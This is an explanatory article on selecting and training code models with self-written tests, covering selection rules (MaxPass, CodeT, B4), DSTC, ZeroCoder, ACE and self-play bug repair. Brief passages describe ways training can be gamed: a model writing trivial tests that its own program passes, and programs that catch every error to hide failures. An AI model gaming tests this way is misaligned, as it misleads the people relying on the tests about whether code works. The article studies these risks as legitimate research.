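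Since the true probabilities are unknown, B4 averages over plausible values, which turns the score into a product of four Beta functions, $B(a,b) = \int_0^1 t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1}\,dt$:

$$B(n_1+1,\,N_1-n_1+1)\; B(n_0+1,\,N_0-n_0+\beta_0)\; B(G+\alpha,\,n-G+1)\; B(R+\alpha,\,m-R+1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of programs, $m$ the number of tests, $G$ the size of the group and $R$ the number of tests it passes. The programs outside the group have $N_1$ results on the tests the group passes, and $n_1$ of these are passes. They have $N_0$ results on the tests the group fails, and $n_0$ of these are passes. A large $\alpha$ favours large groups that pass many tests, much as CodeT does. A large $\beta_0$ penalises any supposition under which many wrong programs pass wrong tests.

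With both settings at 10, the group of s1 and s2 scores $1.20 \times 10^{-12}$, about ten times the score of s3. The same settings pick c1 for the median task. The two small matrices cannot rank the rules, and Chen and colleagues designed one of them to make MaxPass fail, but together they show how the rules differ:

| Rule | Evidence it uses | Median task | Sum task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPass | tests passed | correct | wrong |
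| MBR-EXEC | programs with identical rows | four-way tie | correct |
| MBR-EXEC, soft | partial agreement between rows | wrong | correct |
| CodeT | group size times tests passed | correct | correct |
| CodeDPO | tests passed, weighted by trust | correct | wrong |
| ACES-C | tests passed, weighted by separation | correct | wrong |
| B4 | probability of the whole matrix | correct | correct |

In experiments with five code models and three benchmarks, B4 beat CodeT by an average relative margin of 6% to 12%. On the hardest competition problems, the share of correct choices rose from 16% to as much as 24%. The best value of $\beta_0$ varied between models and benchmarks, and *ZeroCoder* recalibrates the settings as training changes the model.

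Any of these rules could replace the first step of minimax selection without changing the other three. If CodeT selected the program for the sum task, the chosen response would be s1 with u1, the hardest test that s1 passes. The rejected response would still be s4 with u2, so the pair would rank a correct program above a wrong one, and both tests would be correct.

### Two estimates of the same probability

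*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* treats these rules as estimates of one quantity, the probability that a program is correct. The model has incomplete information about what the user wants, but the programs and tests it generates reflect the probabilities it assigns to different interpretations of the task, so a sample of either can be used to estimate the probability that a program is correct.

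One estimate comes from programs. It is the chance that a freshly sampled program behaves exactly like program $c$, written $p(\mathcal{N}_c^\infty)$, and MBR-EXEC estimates it by counting identical rows. The other comes from tests. It is the chance that $c$ passes a freshly sampled test suite, and MaxPass estimates it by counting passes. CodeT multiplies a program-based estimate by a test-based one. A model is code-test calibrated if the two probabilities are equal for every program:

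$$p(\mathcal{N}_c^\infty) = P_t\big(c \text{ passes every test in } t\big)$$

For a calibrated model, MBR-EXEC and MaxPass would perform equally well on average. A model is not calibrated if it often writes a certain faulty program but rarely writes tests that the program passes. In that case the tests reflect knowledge that the programs don't, and MaxPass should do better. Calibration requires only that the model's programs and tests reflect the same beliefs, so a perfectly calibrated model can still be wrong about the task.

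The same framework separates hard estimators from soft ones. A hard estimator counts two programs as alike only if they agree on every test, while a soft one records the share of tests on which they agree. Suppose two programs agree on a random test with probability $\mu$, and a developer samples $m$ test suites of one test each. The hard estimate is 1 with probability $\mu^m$ and 0 otherwise. The soft estimate averages $m$ separate results, so it has mean $\mu$ and variance $\mu(1-\mu)/m$. If the signal-to-noise ratio is the squared mean divided by the variance, then

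$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{soft}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{hard}}} = m\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu} + \frac{1}{\mu^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\mu^{m-1}}\right) \ge m^2$$

The bracket has $m$ terms, each at least 1, which gives the factor of $m^2$. The ratio is at least as big for larger suites. With ten suites and $\mu = 0.8$, it is about 330.

MaxPass also has a hard form, which counts the suites that a program passes in full, and a soft form, which adds up the share of test cases it passes in each suite. By this definition, DSTC uses hard MaxPass, because it gives no credit for satisfying only some of a test's assertions. Under soft MaxPass, a correct program would lose only part of the credit for a test with one wrong assertion.

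A high signal-to-noise ratio does not make a score accurate. A rule that gave every program the same score would have no variance and would be useless. In one comparison with ten test suites per task, soft MaxPass had a ratio of 207 on the hard part of BigCodeBench, while hard MaxPass had 4.7. Yet the soft scores had a slightly lower rank correlation with correctness (0.42 against 0.45). The same happened on two other benchmarks. Soft rules give steadier scores, but experiments are needed to show whether that outweighs the small loss in ranking.

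### Ten programs against ten test suites

In the main experiment of *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, three open-weight models each wrote ten programs and ten test suites per task. The tasks came from the hard part of BigCodeBench, 228 LeetCode puzzles, and 143 tasks that use Qiskit, a quantum computing library. MaxPass beat MBR-EXEC across the models and benchmarks, and soft rules usually beat hard ones.

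The Qiskit results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, show the typical size of these effects. A random choice among the ten programs was correct 42.0% of the time. Hard MBR-EXEC reached 47.7% and soft MBR-EXEC 47.1%, one of the exceptions to the general pattern of soft forms scoring higher. Hard MaxPass reached 48.5% and soft MaxPass 54.1%. Hard CodeT reached 51.3% and soft CodeT 54.1%, the same as soft MaxPass.

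With another model, Qwen3-235B, soft MaxPass also beat B4 on two of the three benchmarks (by 2.2 and 2.7 points) and practically tied with it on LeetCode. Counting partial passes therefore did at least as well as a much more elaborate calculation on all-or-nothing results. DSTC uses hard MaxPass, so counting assertions separately looks like an easy way to improve it, though this experiment covered only selecting programs for immediate use, not training a model on the choices.

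MaxPass does not always beat MBR-EXEC. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, it trailed MBR-EXEC in 8 of 13 combinations of model and benchmark, on problems where some but not all programs were correct. With CodeGen, an early code model, MaxPass chose correctly on 28.6% of these HumanEval problems, less than the 32.5% expected from a random choice. On problems where fewer than half the programs were correct, MaxPass led in 9 of the 13 combinations. Those experiments used older models and 50 or 100 programs per problem. The difference would be expected if agreement between programs works best when correct programs are common, and counting passes works best when the tests are good and there are few programs.

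### What must hold for agreement to find the truth

A selection rule can pick a correct program only if at least one candidate is correct. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, analysed 1,345 archived matrices with 16 programs each. In 774 of them, no program passed the available held-out tests, so no selection rule could have succeeded. A preference label might still rank a bad program above a worse one, but the chosen program would be wrong.

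Correct programs must also pass more tests than wrong ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, turn this condition into an error bound for MaxPass. They pool $K$ generated tests and run all $n$ candidate programs on them. Let $f$ be the chance that a generated test fails a correct reference program. For each wrong candidate, consider the chance that a generated test passes the reference and fails that candidate, and let $g$ be the smallest of these chances. Then

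$$P(\text{MaxPass picks a wrong program}) \le (n-1)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{K(g-f)^2}{2}\right)$$

The bound assumes that at least one candidate is correct, that the tests are independent once the candidates are fixed, and that $g$ is greater than $f$. Each test changes the gap in passes between a correct and a wrong program by at most one, and on average shifts it by at least $g - f$ in favour of the correct program. Over many tests, this average shift outweighs the random variation.

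The guarantee requires many tests. With 16 candidates, $f = 0.1$ and $g = 0.3$, the bound falls below 5% only with at least 286 tests. Xu and colleagues use 16 candidates with one test each for one of their benchmarks. With only 16 tests, the bound stays above 100% unless $g - f$ exceeds 0.58. MaxPass may do much better than the bound in practice. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because a test that fails every program raises $f$ without giving any wrong program an advantage.

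More tests help only when they favour correct programs on average. If the average test favours a particular wrong program, adding tests makes MaxPass more likely to pick it. Chen and colleagues prove, under B4's assumptions, that the accuracy of MaxPass tends to 1 as the number of correct tests grows. Under the same assumptions, they prove that it tends to 0 as the number of wrong programs grows with the tests held fixed, because a wrong program eventually matches or beats the correct ones by chance. CodeT benefits from more programs only if the correct group's share of all programs, multiplied by the number of tests it passes, exceeds the same product for every wrong group. If a wrong group has the larger product, CodeT's error tends to 1 as programs are added.

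The last condition is that errors must not be too alike. B4 states this most explicitly, by assuming that $\theta_0$, the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test, is low. Chen and colleagues found that most estimated values of $\theta_0$ on HumanEval were close to zero. They acknowledge that misreading the task can raise $\theta_0$, because the tests may then describe exactly what the wrong programs do.

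This assumption is still needed when the probabilities are calculated exactly. B4 simplifies the calculation by treating each group as either entirely correct or entirely incorrect, and Cai replaced this shortcut with the exact probability that each program is correct. With B4's default settings, the set of top-ranked programs stayed the same in all 2,421 comparisons on one collection of matrices and all 4,035 on another.

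Cai also constructs two situations that no one can tell apart by any calculation on a pass matrix. In one version of the first situation, a model writes two correct tests, 96% of its programs are correct, and the wrong programs pass each test half the time. In the second, both tests are wrong and only about 1% of the programs are correct. The wrong programs pass each test about 99% of the time because they make the same mistake as the tests. In both situations, 97% of the programs pass both tests, and each of the other three pass/fail patterns accounts for 1%.

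The two situations therefore produce the same matrices with the same probabilities, but the correct programs pass both tests in the first and fail both in the second. With many programs, MaxPass picks a correct one about 99% of the time in the first situation and never in the second. Cai proves that for any rule that uses only the matrix, the success rates in the two situations add up to at most about 99%, so no rule can guarantee a success rate above about 50% in both. B4's default settings treat the second situation as very unlikely. That assumption is reasonable for many tasks, but the matrix contains no evidence for it.

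## What training on these labels has achieved

A pass matrix cannot guarantee a correct label, so the case for minimax selection depends on experiments. Liu and colleagues measured how often their labels were correct and how much training on them improved a model's code.

### How many of the labels are right

Liu and colleagues checked the labels by grading the programs in their pairs with tests written by another model. With minimax selection, the chosen program was correct in 51.9% of pairs, up from 45.1% without it. The rejected program was correct in 16.7%, down from 23.1%. The share of pairs in which a correct program was chosen over a wrong one rose from 26.2% to 36.9%.

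With minimax selection, the chosen program is correct in 51.9% of pairs and is the only correct one in 36.9%, so both programs are correct in 15.0%. The rejected program is correct in 16.7% of pairs, so in 1.7% it is the only correct one and the label is backwards.

| Programs in the pair | Without minimax selection | With minimax selection |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen correct, rejected wrong | 26.2% | 36.9% |
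| Both correct | 18.9% | 15.0% |
| Both wrong | 50.7% | 46.4% |
| Chosen wrong, rejected correct | 4.2% | 1.7% |

Reversed labels do the most damage, and the rule removes more than half of them. Among pairs with exactly one correct program, the share with a reversed label falls from about 14% to about 4%. (What the paper says about ties conflicts with its table. If a tie is a pair whose programs are both correct or both wrong, the table implies a fall from 69.6% to 61.4%.)

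Pairs in which both programs are wrong are far more common, and minimax selection hardly reduces their number. Many of them probably come from tasks that were too hard for the model to solve in any attempt. Training on such a pair may still help if the chosen program is closer to a solution than the rejected one, but a grader that only records whether a program is correct cannot measure that.

The grader's tests can also be wrong. Random mistakes would affect both columns about equally, so the comparison would still be informative. Mistakes the grader shares with the model in training are more serious, because minimax selection favours programs that pass the model's own tests, and a grader with the same mistakes would count some of those programs as correct when they are wrong.

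### Four problems out of 164

The best-known benchmark result concerns StarCoder2-15B, an open code model with 15 billion parameters. HumanEval has 164 problems, and HumanEval+ checks the same problems with more tests, so the percentages convert to small whole numbers:

| StarCoder2-15B | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 72.0% (118 problems) | 62.2% (102) |
| Plain DPO | 70.1% (115) | 62.2% (102) |
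| Plain KTO | 62.8% (103) | 54.3% (89) |
| DSTC | 74.4% (122) | 66.5% (109) |

A gain of four problems could easily be luck. Even if the trained model solved four new problems and lost none, a fair coin would give such a one-sided result one time in eight. The gain of seven on HumanEval+ is better evidence, since the chance is one in 64 if the model lost none. But the model may instead have gained ten problems and lost three, and a coin would give a result at least that lopsided about one time in eleven.

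After plain KTO training, the model solved 15 fewer problems on HumanEval and 13 fewer on HumanEval+. Plain DPO did not improve either score. Preference training can therefore make a code model worse, and DSTC's way of building examples at least prevented that here.

Plain DPO beat DSTC on some of the other benchmark scores. Liu and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of DSTC to see what each contributes, but the results were mixed and no single part clearly explains the gains. They then applied DSTC to a model with 33 billion parameters, where it did worse in one comparison. They did not run plain DPO on that model, so we can't tell how much the selection rule contributed to the results.

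Wu and colleagues found similar harm from another method that pairs programs by their test results. They rebuilt Code-Optimise, a competitor to their own method, using GPT-4o and 100 sampled solutions per problem. Two already instruction-tuned models got worse on HumanEval, falling from 75.6% to 64.6% and from 83.5% to 78.5%, although both improved slightly on MBPP.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model without instruction training, rose from 61.6% to 82.3% with the same method. But for such models, Wu and colleagues used a version of DPO that also trains the model to imitate the chosen program. In a separate experiment on their own dataset, imitating the chosen programs without any rejected ones brought the same model to 87.2%. Much of the apparent gain from preferences may therefore come from good examples. IterPref, their full method, brought the model to 89.6% in 2025, so DSTC's 74.4% is mainly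 of historical interest.

### Training the tester as well

DSTC trains on responses that join a program with a test, so it improves test writing only indirectly. *ZeroCoder*, from April 2026, also uses one model for programs and tests but rewards the two tasks separately. It replaces preference pairs with reinforcement learning. The model writes new programs and tests throughout training, so the labels come from the current model.

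At each step the model writes eight programs and eight tests for a problem, and a selection rule (MaxPass, CodeT or B4) picks a set of programs from the pass matrix. A selected program earns a reward of 1 and every other program earns 0. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, turns each reward $R$ into an advantage by comparing it with the other rewards in the group:

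$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the rule selects three of the eight programs, each of them has an advantage of about 1.29 and each of the other five about −0.77. Training makes the selected programs more likely and the others less likely. When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

To avoid such problems, *ZeroCoder* filters the data before training by the rank of each problem's pass matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows. It keeps only problems whose matrix has rank 2 or more, leaving between 990 and 1,396 of 5,000 problems, depending on the model. This filter is stricter than the one in DSTC. For example, DSTC builds a pair from the matrix of four correct median programs, but this filter discards that matrix because its rows are identical and its rank is therefore 1.

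The experiments cover three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The table gives their average scores on programming benchmarks, in per cent:

| Training | 1.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Fixed tests, written before training | 17.1 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
| Fresh tests, no training in test writing | 16.6 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
| *ZeroCoder* with MaxPass | 18.8 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
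| *ZeroCoder* with CodeT | 20.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| *ZeroCoder* with B4, first setting | 19.5 | 34.6 | 39.8 |
| *ZeroCoder* with B4, second setting | 19.0 | 33.5 | 36.3 |

Training on labels from self-written tests lowered every model's average score when the model learned only to write code. When training covered both writing code and writing tests, every selection rule raised the average. This pattern held for all three models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

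*ZeroCoder* attributes the losses to the tester, which stays weak while the programmer improves. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the first two methods also use a harsher reward. They give a program a reward of 1 only if it passes every test, and before training only 69.1% of the 7B model's tests for MBPP were correct. If eight such tests were independent, all would be correct about 5% of the time. A selection rule tolerates some wrong tests, which may explain part of the improvement. An experiment with a selection rule and an untrained tester would separate the two effects.

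The 7B model's gain depends heavily on B4's settings. The first and second settings, both from earlier work, differ in only one of B4's two parameters but give averages of 39.8% and 36.3%. That gap is wider than the one between the second setting and MaxPass. A developer without labels could not have known which setting to use.

Three of the six scores in the average come from APPS, a collection of programming problems that also supplied the training problems. Those three scores account for more than half of the average gain under the better setting. The model trained under that setting also improved on benchmarks from other sources, going from 15.1% to 20.5% on LiveCodeBench and from 8.0% to 13.7% on Codeforces problems. Its gain on MBPP was small, from 83.6% to 84.9%, but it already did well there.

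### A reward for catching broken copies

The reward for programs comes directly from the selection rule. Tests need a different reward, because a test that every program passes is consistent with any selection and therefore useless. *ZeroCoder* uses mutation testing, a technique from software engineering. A tool makes small changes to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and each altered copy is called a mutant. A good test passes on the original and fails on many of the mutants.

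To score a test, the method draws one of the selected programs at random, calls it $s^*$, and creates mutants of it (13.4 on average). The reward for the test has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{agree}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{mut}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The first part is 1 if $s^*$ passes the test and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of mutants that fail it, and the third is a penalty of −1 for a test that cannot run. The weight $\lambda$ rises smoothly from 1.0 to 1.5 over training, so that the model first learns to write tests that agree with the selected programs and then more demanding ones.

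In the median example, suppose $s^*$ is the correct program c1 and one mutant divides the sum of the two middle values by 3 instead of 2. Both c1 and the mutant pass the test with `[7]`, so that test gets no credit for this mutant. With `[1,2,3,4]`, c1 passes and the mutant fails, because the averaging code affects the result.

Removing the mutation reward lowered the 7B model's programming average from 42.2% to 35.3% under the recalibrated selection rule described below, barely above the untrained model's 34.7%. The smaller models also lost part of their gains, falling from 35.8% to 33.3% and from 21.1% to 19.2%. At least for the largest model, training the tester to agree with selected programs was not enough to improve programming much.

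Better mutation scores did not always come with more accurate tests. With the first B4 setting, the share of LiveCodeBench mutants that the 7B model's tests caught rose from 6.2% to 20.1%, while the share of correct tests fell from 84.4% to 75.2%. With CodeT, both shares rose, to 15.2% and 91.3%. The reward formula may explain part of the trade-off. If it is applied literally, a test with an impossible expected value fails on every mutant and gets the full mutation reward, which is 1.5 by the end of training. A correct test that catches fewer than a third of the mutants gets less. The code may exclude such impossible tests, since the reported mutation scores are too low to include them.

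A more basic limit is that the reward treats $s^*$ as correct. If one small edit would fix a bug in $s^*$, one of its mutants may be the correct program, and tests that reject that mutant then receive a reward.

### When a selection rule goes out of date

Training changes the programs and tests, but the selection rules MaxPass, CodeT and B4 stay the same. *ZeroCoder* calls the resulting loss of accuracy selector drift. It measured this drift by running the rules on 300 training problems at several points in training and checking what fraction of the selected programs failed the official tests. That fraction fluctuated and sometimes rose as training went on.

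This can happen with B4, whose parameter $\beta_0$ expresses how rarely wrong programs should pass wrong tests. Suppose its value suits the model at the start, but training then makes the wrong programs and wrong tests more alike. Wrong programs now pass wrong tests more often, but B4 still treats such agreement as unlikely unless the programs are correct. It therefore selects more wrong programs, training rewards the model for writing them, and the next pass matrix may be even more misleading.

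The proposed remedy, DyB4 (Dynamic B4), sets aside ten problems with trusted solutions and tests. Before each training step, the current model writes programs and tests for these problems, and the method tries 80 combinations of B4's two parameters. It keeps the combination whose selected programs most often pass the trusted tests, and uses it to compute rewards on that step's unlabelled problems. Recalibration takes about 11 of the 574 seconds in a step, and running the programs and mutants takes most of the rest.

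The 7B model averaged 42.2% with DyB4, close to the 43.2% it averaged when trained with trusted solutions and tests for every problem. The 4B model scored 35.8% with DyB4 and 35.4% with the trusted solutions and tests, and the 1.5B model scored 21.1% and 21.6%. These runs are no longer free of labels, though they use labels for only ten problems. The section on outside information discusses how much can be concluded from ten problems.

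For a fair comparison, the other selection rules also received the ten labelled problems, as extra training examples with trusted rewards. The best of them brought the 7B model to 37.4%, 4.8 points below DyB4. But the first B4 setting scored 37.1% with the ten labels and 39.8% without them. Ten correctly labelled problems should not make a model worse, so differences of two or three points between single runs may well be noise. DyB4 came first on all three models, which is better evidence for it than its lead on any one model.

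### Tests that no longer find anything

Huang, Yu and Wei (2026), in *ACE*, see a problem with any method that requires the model to supply the expected answers, because it can work them out only for fairly manageable inputs. Once the model's programs handle those inputs, nearly all of them pass, and the tests mostly confirm what already works. The remaining bugs tend to involve extreme values, unusual formats or very large inputs, for which the model cannot reliably predict the right output.

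ACE therefore asks the model for inputs without expected answers. It runs 16 programs on 16 such inputs and records only whether each program finishes without crashing or running out of time. An input on which some programs fail and others finish becomes a desirable example for KTO, and an input on which every program finishes becomes an undesirable one. ACE discards an input if every program fails on it, because the input is probably invalid. The programs that fail least often become examples for the model to imitate.

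This avoids wrong expected answers but can detect only some kinds of error. In the median example, the program that returns the maximum runs on any ordinary list without crashing, so ACE's inputs would not distinguish it from the correct program. A program can also hide its failures by catching all its own errors and returning an arbitrary value. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that training may reward this.

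To screen out wrong answers, ACE admits a program to the training data only if it passes at least 80% of the trusted tests that come with the dataset. The method needs no ground-truth code, as stated in the abstract, but it does need ground-truth tests. ACE is therefore evidence about what crash-seeking inputs add to a trusted test suite, not about learning without one.

After five rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reportedly rose from 41.7% to 46.7% on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and from 32.4% to 37.5% on LiveCodeBench. The size of the benefit is uncertain, however, because the ablation table lists only 34.8% on CodeContests for the same complete method, also after five rounds on the full training set. That is below the untrained model's 41.7% in the main results, and Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Within the ablation table, replacing the trained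 inputs with random ones lowers the score to 30.7%, which supports the idea behind ACE.

Training raised the MBPP score from 25.6% to 35.8%, but the starting score was low. *ZeroCoder* reports 79.9% on MBPP for a similar Qwen3 model of the same size before any training. The ACE prompt requires a script that reads typed input and prints its output, whereas MBPP problems normally require a function. If that mismatch caused the low starting score, part of the gain may come from learning the expected format.

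Tests can also lose their value when one model earns rewards for both its program and its tests. *Code-A1* points out that if the model sees the program while writing the tests, it can write trivial ones that the program is sure to pass. *ZeroCoder* limits this risk by showing the tester only the problem statement, but then the tests cannot target a particular program's weaknesses. *Code-A1* trains two separate models, so the tester can safely see the code.

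That solution also relies on an answer key. *Code-A1* runs each generated test on a reference solution and replaces any wrong expected value with the solution's output. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, it matched or beat training on human-written tests. ACE and *Code-A1* both produce harder tests than ordinary self-generation does, but they depend on trusted material to decide which programs or expected values are correct.

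### Larger models

The *ZeroCoder* experiments stop at 7 billion parameters because of limited computing power. For larger models, the closest results come from software agents, which can explore a whole codebase, edit files and run commands. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) took an early version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, and trained it as an agent on bugs it created itself.

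The agent begins with a working codebase that contains, say, a correct median function. It removes the branch that averages the two middle values, finds a test that now fails, and removes that test from the suite to hide the bug. In a separate attempt, the same model receives the damaged code and the removed test and has to repair the function. Automatic checks confirm that the tests pass on the original code and that some fail on the code with the bug.

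The agent's reward for creating a bug depends on $s$, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the checks fail} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A bug that the model repairs in one attempt out of eight gets a reward of 0.775, while one that it repairs in seven out of eight gets −0.575. The reward therefore favours bugs that are hard but not impossible to repair, and it adjusts as the model improves. Even with this reward, simply telling the agent to insert bugs led to trivial one-line changes. Wei and colleagues got better results by telling it to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes to the project.

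Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model outscored a version that learned from human-written bug descriptions and tests. These gains are larger than DSTC's and were made on harder tasks, and the training used no human labels.

The method nevertheless has original code that already works, which DSTC lacks. Running a test on that code shows whether the test describes the intended behaviour, so the programmers who wrote it unintentionally provided a way to check the tests.

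Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, got much less from the same approach. They reimplemented it for a Qwen3-Coder model with 30 billion parameters, starting from 101 real software issues. The score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%. That gain is about ten of 731 tasks, roughly the standard deviation between evaluation runs. Imitating solutions from a stronger model raised the score to 30.8%, and self-play in which a stronger model chose suitable tasks and demonstrated repairs raised it to 31.7%.

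In a sample of 63 generated tasks with four repair attempts each, every attempt failed on 47 tasks and every attempt succeeded on 3. As in *ZeroCoder*, a group of attempts with identical rewards gives no learning signal, so 79.4% of the sampled tasks were useless for reinforcement learning. The stronger model solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once in four attempts, so a somewhat better programmer could solve many of them. A small set of starting issues may also have limited the method, and the two studies differ too much to show which factor mattered most.

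## Shared errors and incomplete task descriptions

The selection rules described so far work when wrong programs and wrong tests seldom agree. They agree often if the model makes the same mistake in both the code and the test. Even without such mistakes, the model could fail on a task whose description leaves out part of what the user wants, because running a program reveals nothing about the missing part.

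### The median example, inverted

In the earlier median example, the three wrong programs had different errors, and the one wrong test matched only one of them. Suppose instead that the model writes two correct programs, m1 and m2, and two wrong ones, m3 and m4, that return the upper of the two middle values for lists of even length. Each response also contains a test, and the tests that come with m3 and m4 repeat the mistake.

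| | v1: `[2,1,3]` gives 2 | v2: `[7]` gives 7 | v3: `[1,2,3,4]` gives 3 (wrong) | v4: `[4,8]` gives 8 (wrong) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1: correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| m2: correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| m3: upper middle value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| m4: upper middle value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Programs passing** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | |

Programs m3 and m4 tie with four passes each, so one of them becomes the chosen program. The hardest test it passes is v3 or v4, and both are wrong. The easiest test that some program fails is also v3 or v4, since every program passes the other two. Programs m1 and m2 fail it, so one of them becomes the rejected program. DPO then trains the model to prefer a wrong program with a wrong test to a correct program with a wrong test. If the implementation breaks ties by taking the first candidate, both responses contain v3, and the only difference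 is that the chosen program is broken and the rejected one works.

Minimax selection over the full matrix does worse here than the simple filter that Wei and colleagues used. Each program passes its own test, so the filter would keep all four, and a random draw would pick a correct program half the time. Minimax selection picks a wrong one every time. None of the rival rules reliably picks a correct program. MBR-EXEC has a tie between two groups of equal size. MaxPass, CodeT, mutual scoring and ACES-C all pick m3 or m4, which are wrong, and B4 with both settings at 10 scores their group about 620 times as high as the correct one.

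Sampling more tests does not help either if the model writes the mistaken version of an even-length test more often than the correct one. All four programs agree on odd-length lists, so tests on those lists do not affect the ranking.

A different problem arises when every program has the bug. Suppose three tests use odd-length lists and the fourth correctly expects 6 for `[4,8]`. Every program passes the first three tests and fails the fourth, so the fourth becomes the rejected test. The resulting pair ranks a buggy program with an easy test above a buggy program with the only test that exposes the bug. *CoSPlay* (2026), a method that improves programs and tests together while the model is answering, discards programs that fail every test. It does not discard tests that every program fails, because such a test may be correct and expose a shared bug.

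### Tests written after the code

A shared error can arise because the model misreads the task the same way each time, or because it writes a faulty program and then copies the fault into the test. The copying can happen because a language model bases each word on the text before it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this copying in *On the risk of coding before testing*.

They used five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. The researchers discarded programs that were correct, crashed, or failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. For each task, they kept the remaining program that failed the fewest tests, so its faults were subtle. The model that had written the program then wrote tests, either in the same conversation or in a fresh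 one that contained only the task description. A test detected the fault if the faulty program failed it and the benchmark's reference solution passed it.

Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written independently, in a fresh conversation, caught 25%. The independent tests caught more faults for every model, by margins ranging from 7.9 percentage points for Llama to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini.

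Further comparisons suggest that models make little use of the description when they also have the code. Adding the description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 points on average, whereas removing the code when a model had both raised it by 13.2 points. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or self-checking did not close the gap. With the self-checking prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 and still caught fewer faults. Even deliberately vague task descriptions led to better tests than the code did.

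Tests written from the description often had a lower rate of triggering the faulty behaviour than the others, but they detected more faults. The difference is therefore probably in the expected values, which Konstantinou and colleagues did not grade directly. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, does not reveal the problem. It was similar in both conditions, and *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage is only weakly related to bug detection when a model writes its tests from buggy code.

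The two detection rates apply to deliberately hard faults, and three in four of these go undetected even at the higher rate. The experiment also covers only faulty programs, so it does not show whether a correct program would help the model write a better test.

The order matters for DSTC because its prompt puts the tests last, after the reasoning, the implementation and an explanation of the implementation. A test can therefore copy an error from the program before it, and it still contains that error when run on other programs. If half the responses contain the same bug and their tests repeat it, the matrix will look like the inverted median table. Liu and colleagues report no experiment with a different order.

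Changing the order takes little effort, but the measured benefit is modest. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* compares three orders in a loop where a model revises its programs and tests for ten rounds. On LeetCode puzzles, the model solved 72.1% when it wrote the tests first, 71.1% when it wrote programs and tests independently, and 68.4% when it wrote the programs first. On the other two benchmarks, the results differed by about a point. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, had a model write tests in a separate context before it wrote programs for industrial controllers. The share of correct programs rose from 74.6% to 83.3%, but the method also repaired compilation errors and chose among several candidates, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the order.

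Writing the tests first prevents copying but doesn't help when the model repeats a misreading. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) points out that CodeT assumes errors in code and tests are uncorrelated. It notes that N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and compare the results, also depends on independence. Repeated samples from one model are less independent than programs written by separate teams.

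*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a repeated misreading. A task required choosing at least as many black balls as white ones, but one sampled program always chose equal numbers. An independently generated formal specification contained the same flawed calculation, so it accepted the program's output.

Their remedy is to pose a second problem whose answer is linked to the answer to the first. For example, if the task is to print data in some format, the second problem is to read that format back. The two problems need different algorithms, and a computer can check whether the solutions fit together. A wrong solution passes only if the model makes a matching mistake in the other algorithm. On competition problems, this check raised the probability of selecting a correct program by 16% compared with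 generated tests and similar methods. However, the model rewrites the problem, so a misunderstanding of the requirement could carry over into both versions.

### How many self-written tests are valid

Independent mistakes are common too, and they are easier to remove. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, asked three models to write tests from task descriptions alone. They counted a test as valid if the reference solution passed it. The tasks came from the hard part of BigCodeBench and from LBPP, a set of 161 Python problems written to be harder than the usual benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of valid tests at each stage of their method, ConVerTest:

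| Benchmark and model | Written in one step | After voting | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 62 | 76 | 91 |
| BigCodeBench, Gemma 12B | 35 | 51 | 90 |
| BigCodeBench, GPT-5-mini | 61 | 72 | 86 |
| LBPP, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 54 | 73 | 88 |
| LBPP, Gemma 12B | 38 | 53 | 84 |
| LBPP, GPT-5-mini | 70 | 77 | 84 |

ConVerTest has the model write test stubs, which set up the inputs but leave out the expected result. The model completes each stub several times, and the method keeps the most common completion. Separately, the model drafts programs, writes questions to check each draft, answers them, and revises the program if the answers reveal a flaw.

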